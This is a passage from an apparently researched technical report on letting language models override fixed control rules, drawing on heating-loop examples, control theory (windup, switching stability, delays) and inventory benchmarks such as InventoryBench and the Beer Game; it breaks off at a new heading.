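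The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and an accurate estimate of *Ā*, which Kakade and Langford obtain by restarting the system many times from chosen states. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) describes such guarantees as applying where a table can hold a value for all or nearly all states, and tries to extend them.

A prompted language model seldom comes with an estimate of *Ā*. A simulator can restart a building at five in the morning as often as needed, but it would also have to produce realistic log entries for the model to read. Giving the model random turns also works poorly for rare events, because with one turn in 4,000 steps, it would almost certainly have to follow the formula on the morning of the closure.

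### Departing only where there are enough data

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) restricts where a new policy may depart from the old one, called the baseline. The method counts how often each action occurs in each state in a fixed set of records collected under the baseline. Where an action's count falls below a threshold *N*, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. Among the other actions, it chooses the one that looks best in a model estimated from the records.

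The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline. ζ is a statistical error term minus the improvement estimated from the records. The error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Once it is smaller than the estimated improvement, ζ is negative, so the new policy is better than the baseline with that probability.

The formula requires a great deal of data. Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 25 positions and four moves, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The most that any policy could gain was therefore 0.2, and at 95% confidence the error term falls below that only when *N* exceeds eight million. In their experiments, with a threshold of only 20, even the worst 1% of runs scored at least as well as the baseline on average. The method works with far less data than its guarantee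 requires, but the evidence that it is safe at such low thresholds is experimental.

The method assumes finitely many states and actions, a known baseline, and records collected while that baseline was running. The last assumption is a problem for a fixed rule. If the formula has always sent 55 °C at a given pair of temperatures, every other setpoint has a count of zero there, and the method never permits a departure. The designer would need records from manual operation or from deliberate variation of the setpoint. Laroche and colleagues also tested the method on records from a random policy. It still outperformed its competitors, though it was not completely safe with low thresholds and very small datasets.

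The counts are even smaller when the input includes text. A pair of rounded temperatures may recur hundreds of times in a winter, but a note that plasterers need the east wing at 18 °C until Friday may appear once in the building's lifetime. The method would therefore follow the formula in the cases where reading the log is most useful. A language model that departs from the formula in those cases has to generalise from its training, and neither theorem establishes how reliably it does so.

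Later methods relax the threshold without removing the problem. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a gradual limit that permits less change as uncertainty grows. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under a safe one. It sets this limit from the safe policy's records, to keep the average rate of harm near a level the user chooses. The method requires the safe policy to give some probability to every action the new one might take, but a fixed rule gives all its probability to one action. It also requires the probability of each action under the new policy, which a designer may not be able to get from a commercial language model.

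A language model can come closer to meeting such conditions if it writes a policy instead of choosing each action. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a model writes candidate policies for ordering stock, and the system replays them on past data. The system adopts a candidate only if it can certify from the replay that the candidate is safe relative to a reference policy and better than the current best. A candidate doesn't change between the test and its use, whereas a prompted model's choices may. If no candidate could pass, the theory guarantees a safe fallback but no improvement.

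## Why can sensible-looking overrides destabilise a loop?

An override can look right at the step where the model makes it and still make the loop worse, because its effects carry over into later decisions. The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a marble and a funnel to show how this happens even in a very simple system.

### Deming's funnel

In an experiment described in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007), someone drops a marble through a funnel at a target, marks where it lands and decides whether to move the funnel before the next drop. They can leave the funnel alone, shift it from its current position by the size of the miss in the opposite direction, place it directly over the last landing spot, or place it at the same distance on the other side of the target. Leaving the funnel alone works best, and the two methods that start from the last landing spot send the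 marbles further and further from the target. According to the Deming Institute, Deming called it "tampering" to change a process without first studying why it varies.

If the rule is to keep the funnel over the target, every shift of the funnel is an override, and each one has an obvious justification. For example, if a marble lands 2 cm to the right of the target, it seems sensible to move the funnel 2 cm to the left before the next drop.

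Let *u* be the funnel's position relative to the target and *e* the random scatter of a drop, which has variance σ² and doesn't depend on earlier drops. The marble lands at *y* = *u* + *e*. Suppose that after each drop someone shifts the funnel to cancel a fraction *k* of the miss:

next *u* = *u* − *k* × *y* = (1 − *k*) × *u* − *k* × *e*

After many drops, the variance of *u* settles at a value *V* that one more drop leaves unchanged, so *V* = (1 − *k*)² × *V* + *k*² × σ². Solving this gives *V* = *k*σ²/(2 − *k*). The next drop adds its own scatter:

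variance of *y* = σ² + *k*σ²/(2 − *k*) = 2σ²/(2 − *k*)

| Fraction of the miss corrected, *k* | Variance of *y*, in units of σ² | Standard deviation, in units of σ | Correlation between successive misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | −0.50 |

Full correction doubles the variance because each marble's error is then its own scatter minus the previous marble's scatter. Smaller corrections add less variance, but when the errors are pure noise, making no correction is best.

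A model that supervises an office building could make the same mistake from one day to the next. Suppose the nine o'clock temperature misses its target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 °C, depending on sunshine and how many people come in. If the model fully offsets each day's miss the next day, the standard deviation rises to 1.41 °C.

### How much of an error will last?

Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, replied to Deming that processes disturbed only by pure noise are uncommon in continuous process industries such as oil refining, where active control has worked very well for decades. Pipes foul and raw materials change, so part of today's error will still be there tomorrow.

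To include this, let the level of the process drift by a random amount with variance *q* at each step. The miss then consists of a lasting part, which is the level plus the current correction, and the scatter *e*. The same calculation as before gives:

variance of *y* = (2*k*σ² + *q*) / (*k* × (2 − *k*))

Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the best fraction:

*k*² / (1 − *k*) = *q*/σ²

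If *q* is a tenth of σ², the best *k* is about 0.27, which gives a variance of 1.37σ². The variance is 1.39σ² at *k* = 0.2, 1.47σ² at 0.5 and 2.10σ² at 1. With no correction, it grows without limit. The right size of correction therefore depends on how much of the error is lasting change and how much is noise.

A designer can estimate the noise and the drift from records made while nobody was correcting. The difference between two readings *h* steps apart has a variance of 2σ² + *hq*, so comparing short gaps with long ones separates the noise from the drift. Once corrections are running, successive misses are uncorrelated at the best *k*. Misses that tend to alternate between too high and too low indicate that the corrections are too large, while misses that tend to stay on one side indicate that they are too small.

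Suppose a rule corrects 27% of each miss. A language model is given the latest miss and the recommended action, rates the correction as too small, and overrides it with one that cancels the whole miss. Each override moves the process in the direction the error indicates, but it counts the error a second time, because the rule's recommendation already accounts for it. The variance therefore rises from 1.37σ² under the rule alone to 2.10σ², an increase of about 53%.

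The model could still help if it had information about the error that isn't in the temperature readings. For example, the building log may include a note that a cold morning was caused by a door propped open for an hour, or by a broken window that will take a week to repair. The best response is to correct none of the error for the door and all of it for the window, but the rule corrects 27% in both cases. If the model could always separate lasting change from noise, the variance would fall by about 20%, from 1.37σ² to 1.10σ². When the noise and drift are normally distributed, no method that uses only the temperatures could achieve this.

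The best frequency of correction also depends on what each correction costs. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, start from Box and Jenkins's 1963 work on machine tools, where every adjustment costs the same however small it is. The best policy there is a dead band, which means forecasting the next deviation and adjusting only if the forecast falls outside a band around the target, by enough to cancel the whole forecast deviation. The forecast is a running average that gives the newest reading the weight *k*, so a single odd reading rarely triggers a change.

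Del Castillo and Göb also cite a 1993 result by Jensen and Vardeman that a dead band is the best policy when adjustments contain random errors, even if the adjustments cost nothing. A model that is slightly inaccurate each time it overrides the rule should therefore leave small deviations alone.

### Correcting again before the first correction arrives

In the funnel, the next drop shows the effect of a shift, but heating takes longer. Suppose, for simplicity, that a change in the water temperature reaches the offices all at once after an hour, or four steps, and that water 10 °C hotter warms them by 1 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, water at 55 °C holds the offices at 20 °C. The heating formula recommends 55 °C when the offices are at 20 °C, so the formula alone leaves them 1 °C below target indefinitely. As Åström and Murray (2020) explain in their textbook *Feedback Systems*, controllers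 that respond only to the present error typically leave a lasting shortfall of this kind.

A model therefore has a good reason to override the formula, and holding the water at 65 °C would solve the problem within an hour. But suppose it acts more cautiously, changing its last setpoint at every step by enough to cancel half the error it sees. At 7:00 it sends 60 °C. The offices are still at 20 °C at 7:15, 7:30 and 7:45 because the first correction hasn't reached them, so the model sends 65, 70 and 75 °C. The offices pass 21 °C at 8:15 and reach 22.25 °C by 9:00. The model's reductions also take effect late, so the temperature falls to 19.5 °C at 10:45 before climbing to 22.8 °C at 12:30. The swings keep growing, while under the formula alone the offices would have stayed at 20 °C.

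When a correction takes effect by the next reading, this kind of loop is stable for any *k* between 0 and 2. With the hour's delay, the upper limit falls to about 0.45, and the loop avoids overshooting the target only if *k* is about 0.1 or less. The model's response time adds to the delay and can lower both limits.

The model can safely make larger corrections if it subtracts the ones it has already sent that have not yet taken effect. To do this, it needs a record of its recent actions and a reasonable estimate of the delay. A prompt that contains only the current temperatures and the recommended action provides neither. Orders in supply chains swing for the same reason, when people reorder goods that a supplier has already shipped.

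### Blocking a controller that accumulates error

An engineer could also remove the 1 °C shortfall by changing the rule. The usual method is integral action, which adds up the error over time and keeps increasing the correction until the error is gone. Suppose the heating formula gets an extra term that raises the water setpoint by 1 °C for every degree-hour the offices are too cold, and lowers it at the same rate when they are too warm. The running total becomes part of the state from which the rule computes its action. At 0 °C outside, the term settles at 15 °C, which raises the setpoint from 50 to 65 °C and holds the offices at 21 °C.

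Now the building closes, and the model overrides the formula with 35 °C. The offices cool to 18 °C and stay there for eight hours. The formula keeps adding up the 3 °C error, which its recommendations cannot correct because the boiler isn't following them. By the end it has accumulated 24 degree-hours, so when the model stops overriding, the setpoint is 24 °C too high. The total can return to its proper value only if the offices are too warm for as many degree-hours, for example by 2 °C for twelve hours. The override may have been correct, but it leaves the building overheated after people return.

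Control engineers call this integral windup. Åström and Murray illustrate it with a simulated car on cruise control that reaches a hill so steep that full throttle can barely restore its speed. The controller keeps accumulating error on the way up. Twenty seconds after reaching the hill, the car is back at its set speed, but the controller's output is still above full throttle. The car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

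Windup also distorts the recommendation the model receives. During the closure, the recommended action rises by 3 °C an hour, although nothing about the building has changed. A model that interprets this rise as growing urgency may abandon a good override. Capping the setpoint does not solve the problem. According to Control Guru, a website on process control, a limit on the output does not stop the total from growing.

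The standard remedy is bumpless transfer. While someone else is in control, the controller adjusts its running total so that its own output follows the action being carried out. Åström and Murray do this by feeding the difference between that output and the action back into the total. When the controller takes over again, it starts from the current action, so there is no jump.

In the office building, the formula would then resume at 35 °C and at first raise the setpoint by only 3 °C an hour, which is too slow if people are about to arrive. Freezing the total at 15 °C during the override would be better, because the formula would immediately give a setpoint of 80 °C to warm the cold offices. The designer has to choose between a smooth return and a fast one based on the reason for the override. In either case, the software has to signal to the controller that an override is in force.

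### Switching between two good controllers

Alternating between the rule and the model can make a system unstable, even if each would control it well alone. *Joint spectral radius and forbidden products* (Vladimirov, 2024) gives a pair of 2×2 matrices that show this with little arithmetic. The version below multiplies the matrices by two and treats the two numbers they act on as temperature errors in the east and west wings of a building.

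Both wings start 1 °C from their targets. Under the rule, the east wing's next error is twice the west wing's current error, and the west wing's error falls to zero. Under the model's action, the west wing's next error is twice the east wing's current error, and the east wing's error falls to zero.

| Step | Rule at every step (east, west) | Model at every step (east, west) | Rule and model in turn (east, west) |
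|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

The error disappears in two steps if the model never overrides the rule or always does, but overriding at every second step doubles the error each time. No real heating system behaves quite like this, but the example shows that a designer who has tested the rule alone and the model alone, and found both stable, still doesn't know whether the loop is stable when the model overrides the rule only some of the time.

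Suitable switching can also sometimes stabilise a system that every one of its controllers would make unstable on its own (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, 2007). *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) includes an example of a system that is stable overall even though it spends more time in unstable modes than in stable ones.

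Switching between stable controllers is safe if it is slow enough. The dwell time is the minimum time each controller must stay active before the next switch. In the example, a dwell time of two steps is enough because either controller removes the whole error in that time. In a real system, it must be long enough for the disturbance from one switch to die down before the next.

A looser condition, average dwell time, limits only the average interval between switches, so some switches can follow one another quickly. It needs its own safety margin, because an interval that is safe as a minimum may not be safe as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. A daily cap on overrides also allows rapid switching, so it can't replace a minimum holding time. In the two-wing building, a burst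 of ten alternating steps would multiply the error by 1,024, even if the model made no more overrides that day.

A designer can do without a dwell time if both controllers reduce the same measure of error, called a common Lyapunov function, at every step, whatever the state. No order of switching can then make the error grow. Finding such a function can be difficult, and Shorten and colleagues report that deciding the stability of switched systems is computationally intractable or even undecidable in general.

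Language models make rapid switching more likely because they can give different answers to the same prompt. When the case for an override is borderline, a model may override at 9:00, follow the rule at 9:15 and override again at 9:30, even though the building has hardly changed. Network engineers call similar behaviour flapping when a load balancer keeps moving traffic back and forth between servers. Du and Chan find that researchers have done little analysis of stability when language models trigger the switches.

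### What a stability guarantee would require

Du and Chan outline how one might prove that a control loop stays stable with a language model in it. They begin with a property called input-to-state stability, which means that the loop tolerates bounded disturbances:

size of the error at time *t* ≤ β(initial error, *t*) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The term β shrinks to zero over time, so the effect of the loop's starting state eventually dies out. The term γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size.

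The simplified building has this property under the original heating formula, without the accumulating term. Any deviation from 20 °C halves every hour, and a departure of 10 °C from the recommended water temperature shifts the office temperature by 1 °C an hour later. If a clamp keeps the water temperature within 20 °C of the current recommendation, γ is 4 °C. A constant departure of −20 °C would cool the offices by only 1.3 °C, because the formula compensates for part of it. To reach 4 °C, the model would have to reverse its departure every hour, in time with the building's delay.

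Du and Chan apply the idea to the parameter arrangement. They treat the model's choice as an ideal value plus an error. If the controller's action changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its parameters, a bounded error in the parameters causes a bounded disturbance to the action. If the loop with ideal parameters is also input-to-state stable, the loop with the model keeps a "practical" guarantee, meaning that the system ends up within some distance of its target, though not necessarily on it. That distance grows with the bound on the model's error and with the interval between calls to the model, since a bad choice stays in force until the next call.

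Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem". No one has proved its central premise, a general bound on how wrong a language model's choice can be. Du and Chan note that a model's output probabilities don't supply one. Methods such as conformal prediction, which uses past errors to estimate how far off new answers may be, attach statistical guarantees to some outputs, but none yet provides the uniform bound the template needs.

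Their formal condition is also weaker than a fixed bound, because it only makes large errors improbable. If the chance of a setpoint error above 10 °C were one in 1,000 per call, then with 96 calls a day the building would have such an error about every ten days on average. The errors may come in clusters, since an outdated log entry can skew the model's output at every step until someone deletes it.

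In the override arrangement, the designer can limit the disturbance without knowing how accurate the model is, by clamping the model's action to a range around the recommended one, as in the 20 °C example. The designer still has to show that the rule's own loop, including its delays and any accumulated error, tolerates disturbances of that size. Even then, the guarantee covers only stability, so the offices could still swing between 16 and 24 °C when the formula alone would have held them at 20 °C.

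Without a clamp, feedback can make the bound fail, because the model's errors depend on the state it receives and that state depends on its earlier errors. In the example with the hour's delay, the model never tried to correct more than half of the observed error, yet its departures from the rule grew along with the swings they were causing.

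## Does a model with override power beat the rule alone in inventory control?

A shop that keeps reordering stock runs a feedback loop, with a delay between each order and its delivery. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that could override the rule's orders with the rule alone. The model scored higher on average, but most of the gain came from one weakness in the rule. When demand was steady, the overrides made results slightly worse.

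### The ordering rule

In the InventoryBench benchmark, a shop sells one product for about 50 periods. In each period it places an order, receives any deliveries that are due and meets as much customer demand as its stock allows. It earns a fixed profit on each unit sold and pays a holding cost on each unit left over. Customers who find the shelf empty buy nothing, but the shop still learns how much they wanted, so running out doesn't distort its demand records as it can in a supermarket.

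Inventory researchers call the rule a capped base-stock policy. It sets a target for the units on the shelf plus those on the way, and orders the difference:

target = (1 + *L*) × *m* + *z* × √(1 + *L*) × *s*

*L* is the promised delivery time in periods, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of all demand so far. The safety margin *z* depends on the critical fractile, which is the profit per unit divided by profit plus holding cost. The margin is larger when a missed sale costs more relative to a leftover unit.

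Suppose demand has averaged 100 units per period with a standard deviation of 25, deliveries take four periods, a sale earns €4, and a leftover unit costs €1 per period. The critical fractile is 0.8, which gives a *z* of 0.84. The target for stock on hand and on order is therefore 500 + 0.84 × 55.9, or 547 units. With 90 units on the shelf and 370 on the way, the rule orders 87. No single order can exceed *m* + 1.645 × *s*, here 141 units, so a shop that starts with no stock builds it up over several periods.

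The rule can't detect a missing delivery. If 100 of the 370 units never arrive, it keeps counting them, and the shop's real stock stays 100 units below the target. As more orders go missing, units that never arrived make up more of the stock counted towards the target, and the recommended order shrinks towards zero.

### What the model sees and may change

In every period, the model receives the current stock level, the orders in transit, past demand, and the rule's recommended order with the figures used to calculate it. For real products, it also receives the date and a product description, which the rule can't use.

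The prompt includes the rule's formula and a list of its limits. The rule relies on the promised delivery time, gives old and recent demand equal weight, treats each period's demand as independent, and can't detect lost orders or lasting shifts in demand. The prompt instructs the model to override the recommendation when it finds a late or lost shipment, a shift in demand, or a seasonal pattern.

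Each decision is a fresh call to the model. It retains its earlier reasoning only through short notes it writes for itself, such as a note that demand has moved from about 100 to about 200. The prompt instructs it to record only lasting changes it has evidence for and to delete notes that stop being true. The model may override the rule with any order quantity in any period, with no clamp or gate.

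Baek and colleagues compared this arrangement with the rule alone, the model alone, and a parameter arrangement, in which the model estimates delivery time and demand and the rule computes the order from those estimates. They ran each on 1,320 test cases. In 720 cases, demand is artificial and follows one of ten patterns, such as steady demand, a sudden jump or a gradual decline. The other 600 use 2019 sales of 200 H&M fashion products. Depending on the case, orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or unpredictably, with each order equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive.

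A case's score is the shop's profit divided by what it would have earned by meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock. If customers want 5,000 units that each earn €4 before holding costs, and the shop sells 4,500 while paying €3,000 in holding costs, it makes €15,000 of a possible €20,000 and scores 0.75. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* describes a score of 1.0 as perfect foresight with unlimited supply. *SabreAgent* (2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, points out that this score is attainable only when deliveries are immediate.

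The benchmark counts any loss as zero, which keeps a few large losses from dominating the average but also hides their size. Suppose the rule scores 0.3 on each of two products, and a model that overrides it scores 0.7 on one and −2.0 on the other. The benchmark would give the model an average of 0.35 and the rule 0.30, although the model lost money overall. With a four-period delay and a holding cost equal to the profit per unit, Gemini 3 Flash alone averaged 0.000 on six of the ten artificial demand patterns. It made essentially no profit in those cases, and the scores don't show how much it lost.

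### Lost orders account for most of the gain

The table gives the average scores with Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model from Google. The column for known delivery times combines Baek and colleagues' separate averages for artificial and real products.

| Arrangement | All cases | Known delivery times | Orders may go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.590 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.565 | 0.353 |
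| Override | 0.538 | 0.614 | 0.385 |
| Parameter | 0.501 | 0.631 | about 0.24 |

(For the last figure, the paper's text gives 0.218, but its overall average and detailed results imply about 0.24.)

The rule with model overrides scored 21% higher overall than the rule alone, a difference far larger than the margins of error of about 0.02. But about five-sixths of the improvement came from the one-third of cases in which orders could go missing. Where delivery times were known, overrides raised the average score by only 0.024.

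In one published example of a good override, the rule recommended ordering nothing for an H&M strap top because 936 units were supposedly on the way. The model identified several shipments that were at least four periods old and had never arrived. It reduced the count to 390 units, compared that with demand of about 230 per period, and ordered 210.

A designer could have built this correction into the rule. In these cases, orders arrive within three periods or never, so a rule that wrote off older orders would stop counting phantom units. The benchmark doesn't show how much of its advantage the model would keep over a rule repaired this way. Baek and colleagues defend the simple rule by arguing that each such extension, such as detecting shifts or fitting trends, needs its own method and careful tuning, whereas a language model can attempt all of them without special preparation. But for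 a known failure, repairing the rule is likely to take fewer resources and be more predictable.

The parameter arrangement did poorly with missing orders because the model could change the delivery time and the demand estimates but not the number of units on the way. It could compensate for a lost order only by overstating demand or the delivery time. A fourth input for lost units might close much of the gap to the override arrangement, but this was not tested.

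Seeing a bad recommendation can also lower a model's score. When orders could go missing and a sale earned 19 times the holding cost, Gemini alone scored 0.623 on the H&M products and 0.578 when it also received the rule's recommendation. Grok 4.1 Fast, a small model from xAI, scored 0.622 alone and 0.517 with the recommendation. Both models probably ordered less because they saw a recommendation based on phantom units.

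### Real and imagined changes in demand

The next table shows how much the value of overrides depended on the demand pattern. It covers only cases with known delivery times, again with Gemini 3 Flash.

| Demand | Rule alone | Override | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.802 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Sudden rise | 0.774 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Upward trend | 0.626 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
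| Downward trend | 0.521 | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| Change in variability | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.660 |
| Regular cycle | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| Several shifts | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Temporary spike or dip | 0.651 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
| Each period resembles the last | 0.756 | 0.708 | 0.717 |
| H&M products | 0.486 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

Overrides helped when demand made a lasting shift in one direction. They also helped on the H&M products, where the model could take the season into account. In March, for example, it expected swimwear sales to rise, and by November it treated the same item as out of season. On the other six artificial patterns, the rule alone did as well or better. The benchmark's average therefore depends on how many cases of each kind its designers included. A shop with steady demand and reliable suppliers would have done slightly worse by letting this model override the rule.

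Baek and colleagues found that when demand was steady, the model sometimes mistook random variation for a real change. In one case, demand varied around 100 with a standard deviation of about 25, and in period 9 it reached 145. The model noted a possible new baseline and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The model kept revising its notes instead of dropping the idea, and by period 14 it was describing the end of a surge that had never happened. The notes are meant to preserve useful discoveries, but in this case they preserved a mistake through several more decisions.

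A demand of 145 is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and a value that high occurs by chance about twice in 50 periods of normally distributed demand. In a case with a real shift, demand jumped to 273, almost seven standard deviations above its old mean. The model first treated this as a possible outlier, then raised its demand estimate to about 220 after the next period's demand was 170. It handled this obvious change well, but a basic statistical test would also have distinguished the two cases.

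The parameter arrangement did better than overrides for every pattern in which overrides clearly beat the rule. When delivery times were known, the model's contribution was its forecast, and the rule was better at turning a forecast into an order. The rule's advantage at this was largest when several orders were on the way at once, because the model then had to keep track of them all.

### Overstocking when it is expensive

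The right amount of stock depends on how much a sale earns relative to the cost of holding a unit. If holding a unit for one period costs as much as selling it earns, the shop should often run out. If selling it earns 19 times as much as holding it costs, the shop should almost always have stock left over. Baek and colleagues measured how strongly each arrangement responded to this difference by calculating the share of periods that ended with stock left over.

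| Arrangement (Gemini 3 Flash) | Profit equals holding cost | Profit is 19 times holding cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 47.0% | 59.7% | 12.7 points |
| Parameter | 58.6% | 69.1% | 10.5 points |
| Override | 67.2% | 74.1% | 6.9 points |
| Model alone | 73.6% | 76.4% | 2.8 points |

The final order responded less to cost when the model had more influence over it. The model alone kept almost the same stock whether storage was cheap or expensive. The ranking of the four arrangements is clear, but the percentages are hard to judge because delivery delays prevent even a good policy from matching the ideal share.

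Because the model tends to hold plenty of stock, its overrides helped when a sale earned much more than the holding cost and hurt when the two were equal. On artificial demand with a four-period delay, overrides raised the average score from 0.777 to 0.800 when a sale earned 19 times the holding cost, but lowered it from 0.268 to 0.203 when it earned only as much as the holding cost. Overrides helped most overall on the H&M products with missing orders, but even there they lowered the score from 0.152 to 0.070 when profit equaled holding cost. The model may have correctly inferred that orders were missing but ordered too much to replace them.

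### Other models and later results

Baek and colleagues repeated the tests with Grok 4.1 Fast and with GPT-5 Mini, a small model from OpenAI. With override power, Grok scored 0.514 overall and GPT-5 Mini 0.461, compared with 0.445 for the rule alone. Grok's results followed the same pattern as Gemini's, with the parameter arrangement scoring best when delivery times were known. GPT-5 Mini scored almost the same in all three arrangements that used it. Baek and colleagues take these similar scores, rather than a count of overrides, as a sign that it tended to ignore the recommendation.

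Almost all of the difference in how much each model improved on the rule came from how it handled lost orders. With known delivery times, the override arrangement averaged 0.614 with Gemini, 0.604 with Grok and 0.605 with GPT-5 Mini, all slightly above the rule's 0.590. When orders could go missing, it averaged 0.385 with Gemini, about 0.33 with Grok and about 0.17 with GPT-5 Mini, against the rule's 0.154. Grok and GPT-5 Mini also responded less to holding costs than the rule did.

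All three are small models from 2025, and current models may detect lost orders more reliably. *SabreAgent* recalculated the published results from the case-level data and reproduced the overall scores. In its breakdown, Gemini did better with the recommendation than without it in all six combinations of demand type (artificial or real) and delivery type (three kinds). This is good evidence that seeing the recommendation helped Gemini on average, though it hurt in some cases within those groups.

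In newer work, the model tends to be less directly involved in individual orders. *SabreAgent* uses a language model during policy design. *gym-invmgmt* (2026) benchmarks 29 inventory methods that don't use language models and adds one in which a language model chooses a strategy and a deterministic controller places the orders.

### People overriding the rule and the model

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people managed stock for three H&M products. Each person managed all three, using a different mode for each product, assigned at random. In the first mode, they saw the rule's recommendation and chose the order. In the second, they also saw the order the model would place and the model's reasoning. In the third, the model placed the orders and people could send it guidance every four periods.

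| Who chose the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Model that saw the rule's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Model, with a person's guidance | 0.464 |
| Person who saw both recommendations | 0.534 |

People who could override both the rule and the model did best, and significantly better than the model alone. A quarter of the orders for trousers never arrived. The model sometimes missed this and followed the rule's low recommendation, while many participants ordered more. Participants also reacted to jumps in demand and cut orders of blazers over the summer. By a conservative estimate, at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model's advice than either they or the model would have done alone.

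Guidance every four periods didn't have the same effect, even though some participants explicitly told the model to ignore the count of units on the way. Baek and colleagues suggest that a stronger model or a better way of passing on instructions might change this. The experiment used only three products, and one had the lost orders that the rule handles worst, so the rule was easy to improve on.

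### Swings in a chain of companies

InventoryBench leaves out the strain that overrides can put on suppliers, which can matter a great deal in practice. Its suppliers deliver in the same way whatever the shop orders, even if a model orders 300 units in one period and none in the next two. In a real supply chain, the supplier has to cope with those swings and may pass them on.

Researchers usually study this question with the Beer Game, an MIT classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Only the retailer sees customer demand, while the others see the orders from the company they supply. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, and small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings in orders further up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. It happens partly because players don't fully count orders that haven't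 arrived yet, so they order the same goods again. Researchers measure the effect by dividing the variance of a company's orders by the variance of customer demand.

Most studies with language models use the model-alone arrangement. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models from DeepSeek and OpenAI played the game with random demand from a fixed, known distribution. The variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. A simple rule that followed recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect. Showing the models the other companies' stock reduced the swings for all four sets of models.

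*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) compared three small models with two scripted policies in a similar four-company chain. One policy passed on the order it received. The other was a textbook base-stock rule with a forecast that gave recent demand more weight. The table shows order variance relative to customer demand when there was no disruption.

| Who placed the orders | Retailer | Supplier at the top of the chain | Share of decisions that ordered nothing |
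|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-on policy | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Base-stock rule | 5.8 | 40.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 47% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 60% |

DeepSeek and Luna often let stock run down and then ordered a large batch, although placing an order was free in the game. A model that did this with override power would replace the rule's steady recommended orders with occasional large ones. But the base-stock rule also amplified demand 41 times at the top of the chain. A model that overrode the rule to smooth orders could improve the whole chain, and a test on a single shop wouldn't show that improvement.

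Amar's most useful result for testing overrides is that failed calls can look like erratic decisions by the model. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, and the software mistakenly recorded each failure as an order of zero. An override system could instead use the rule's recommended order when a call fails.

When Amar reran the same games with the same customer demand and no failed calls, Luna's bullwhip ratio at the top of the chain went from 8.0 to 134.2 in one case. A fire at the supplier seemed to multiply the swings in Luna's factory orders by six in the second round of tests, but made hardly any difference in the first. Running each case only once or twice could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about whether overrides beat the rule alone.

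### How much results vary between identical runs

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* by running the same 25-week Beer Game 30 times with each of several models. The models placed every order themselves. The study compared them with student teams and had no rule-alone baseline.

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
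|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without further training, the supply chain run by Qwen cost 77% less than the one run by students, and the one run by GPT-5 Mini cost 33% less, but a bad run with either model could cost about twice that model's average. Differences between runs with the same setup grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week, because a small difference in an early order changed the stock on which later decisions were based. These differences appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week.

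Asking Qwen 10 or 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the variation comes largely from poor ordering habits that recur across repeated answers, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting orders already on the way. Training Qwen on simulated supply chains with cost as the feedback worked much better. A simple budget that no order could exceed also cut costs, by 25% for GPT-5 Mini and 41% for Llama but only 3% for Qwen.

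Telling the models each week's customer demand lowered costs, but giving them figures on stock already in the pipeline often made the swings worse. A rule subtracts that stock when it calculates a recommended order, so the recommendation could be more useful to a model than the raw figures. This experiment didn't include recommended orders.

### Overreacting to a typhoon warning

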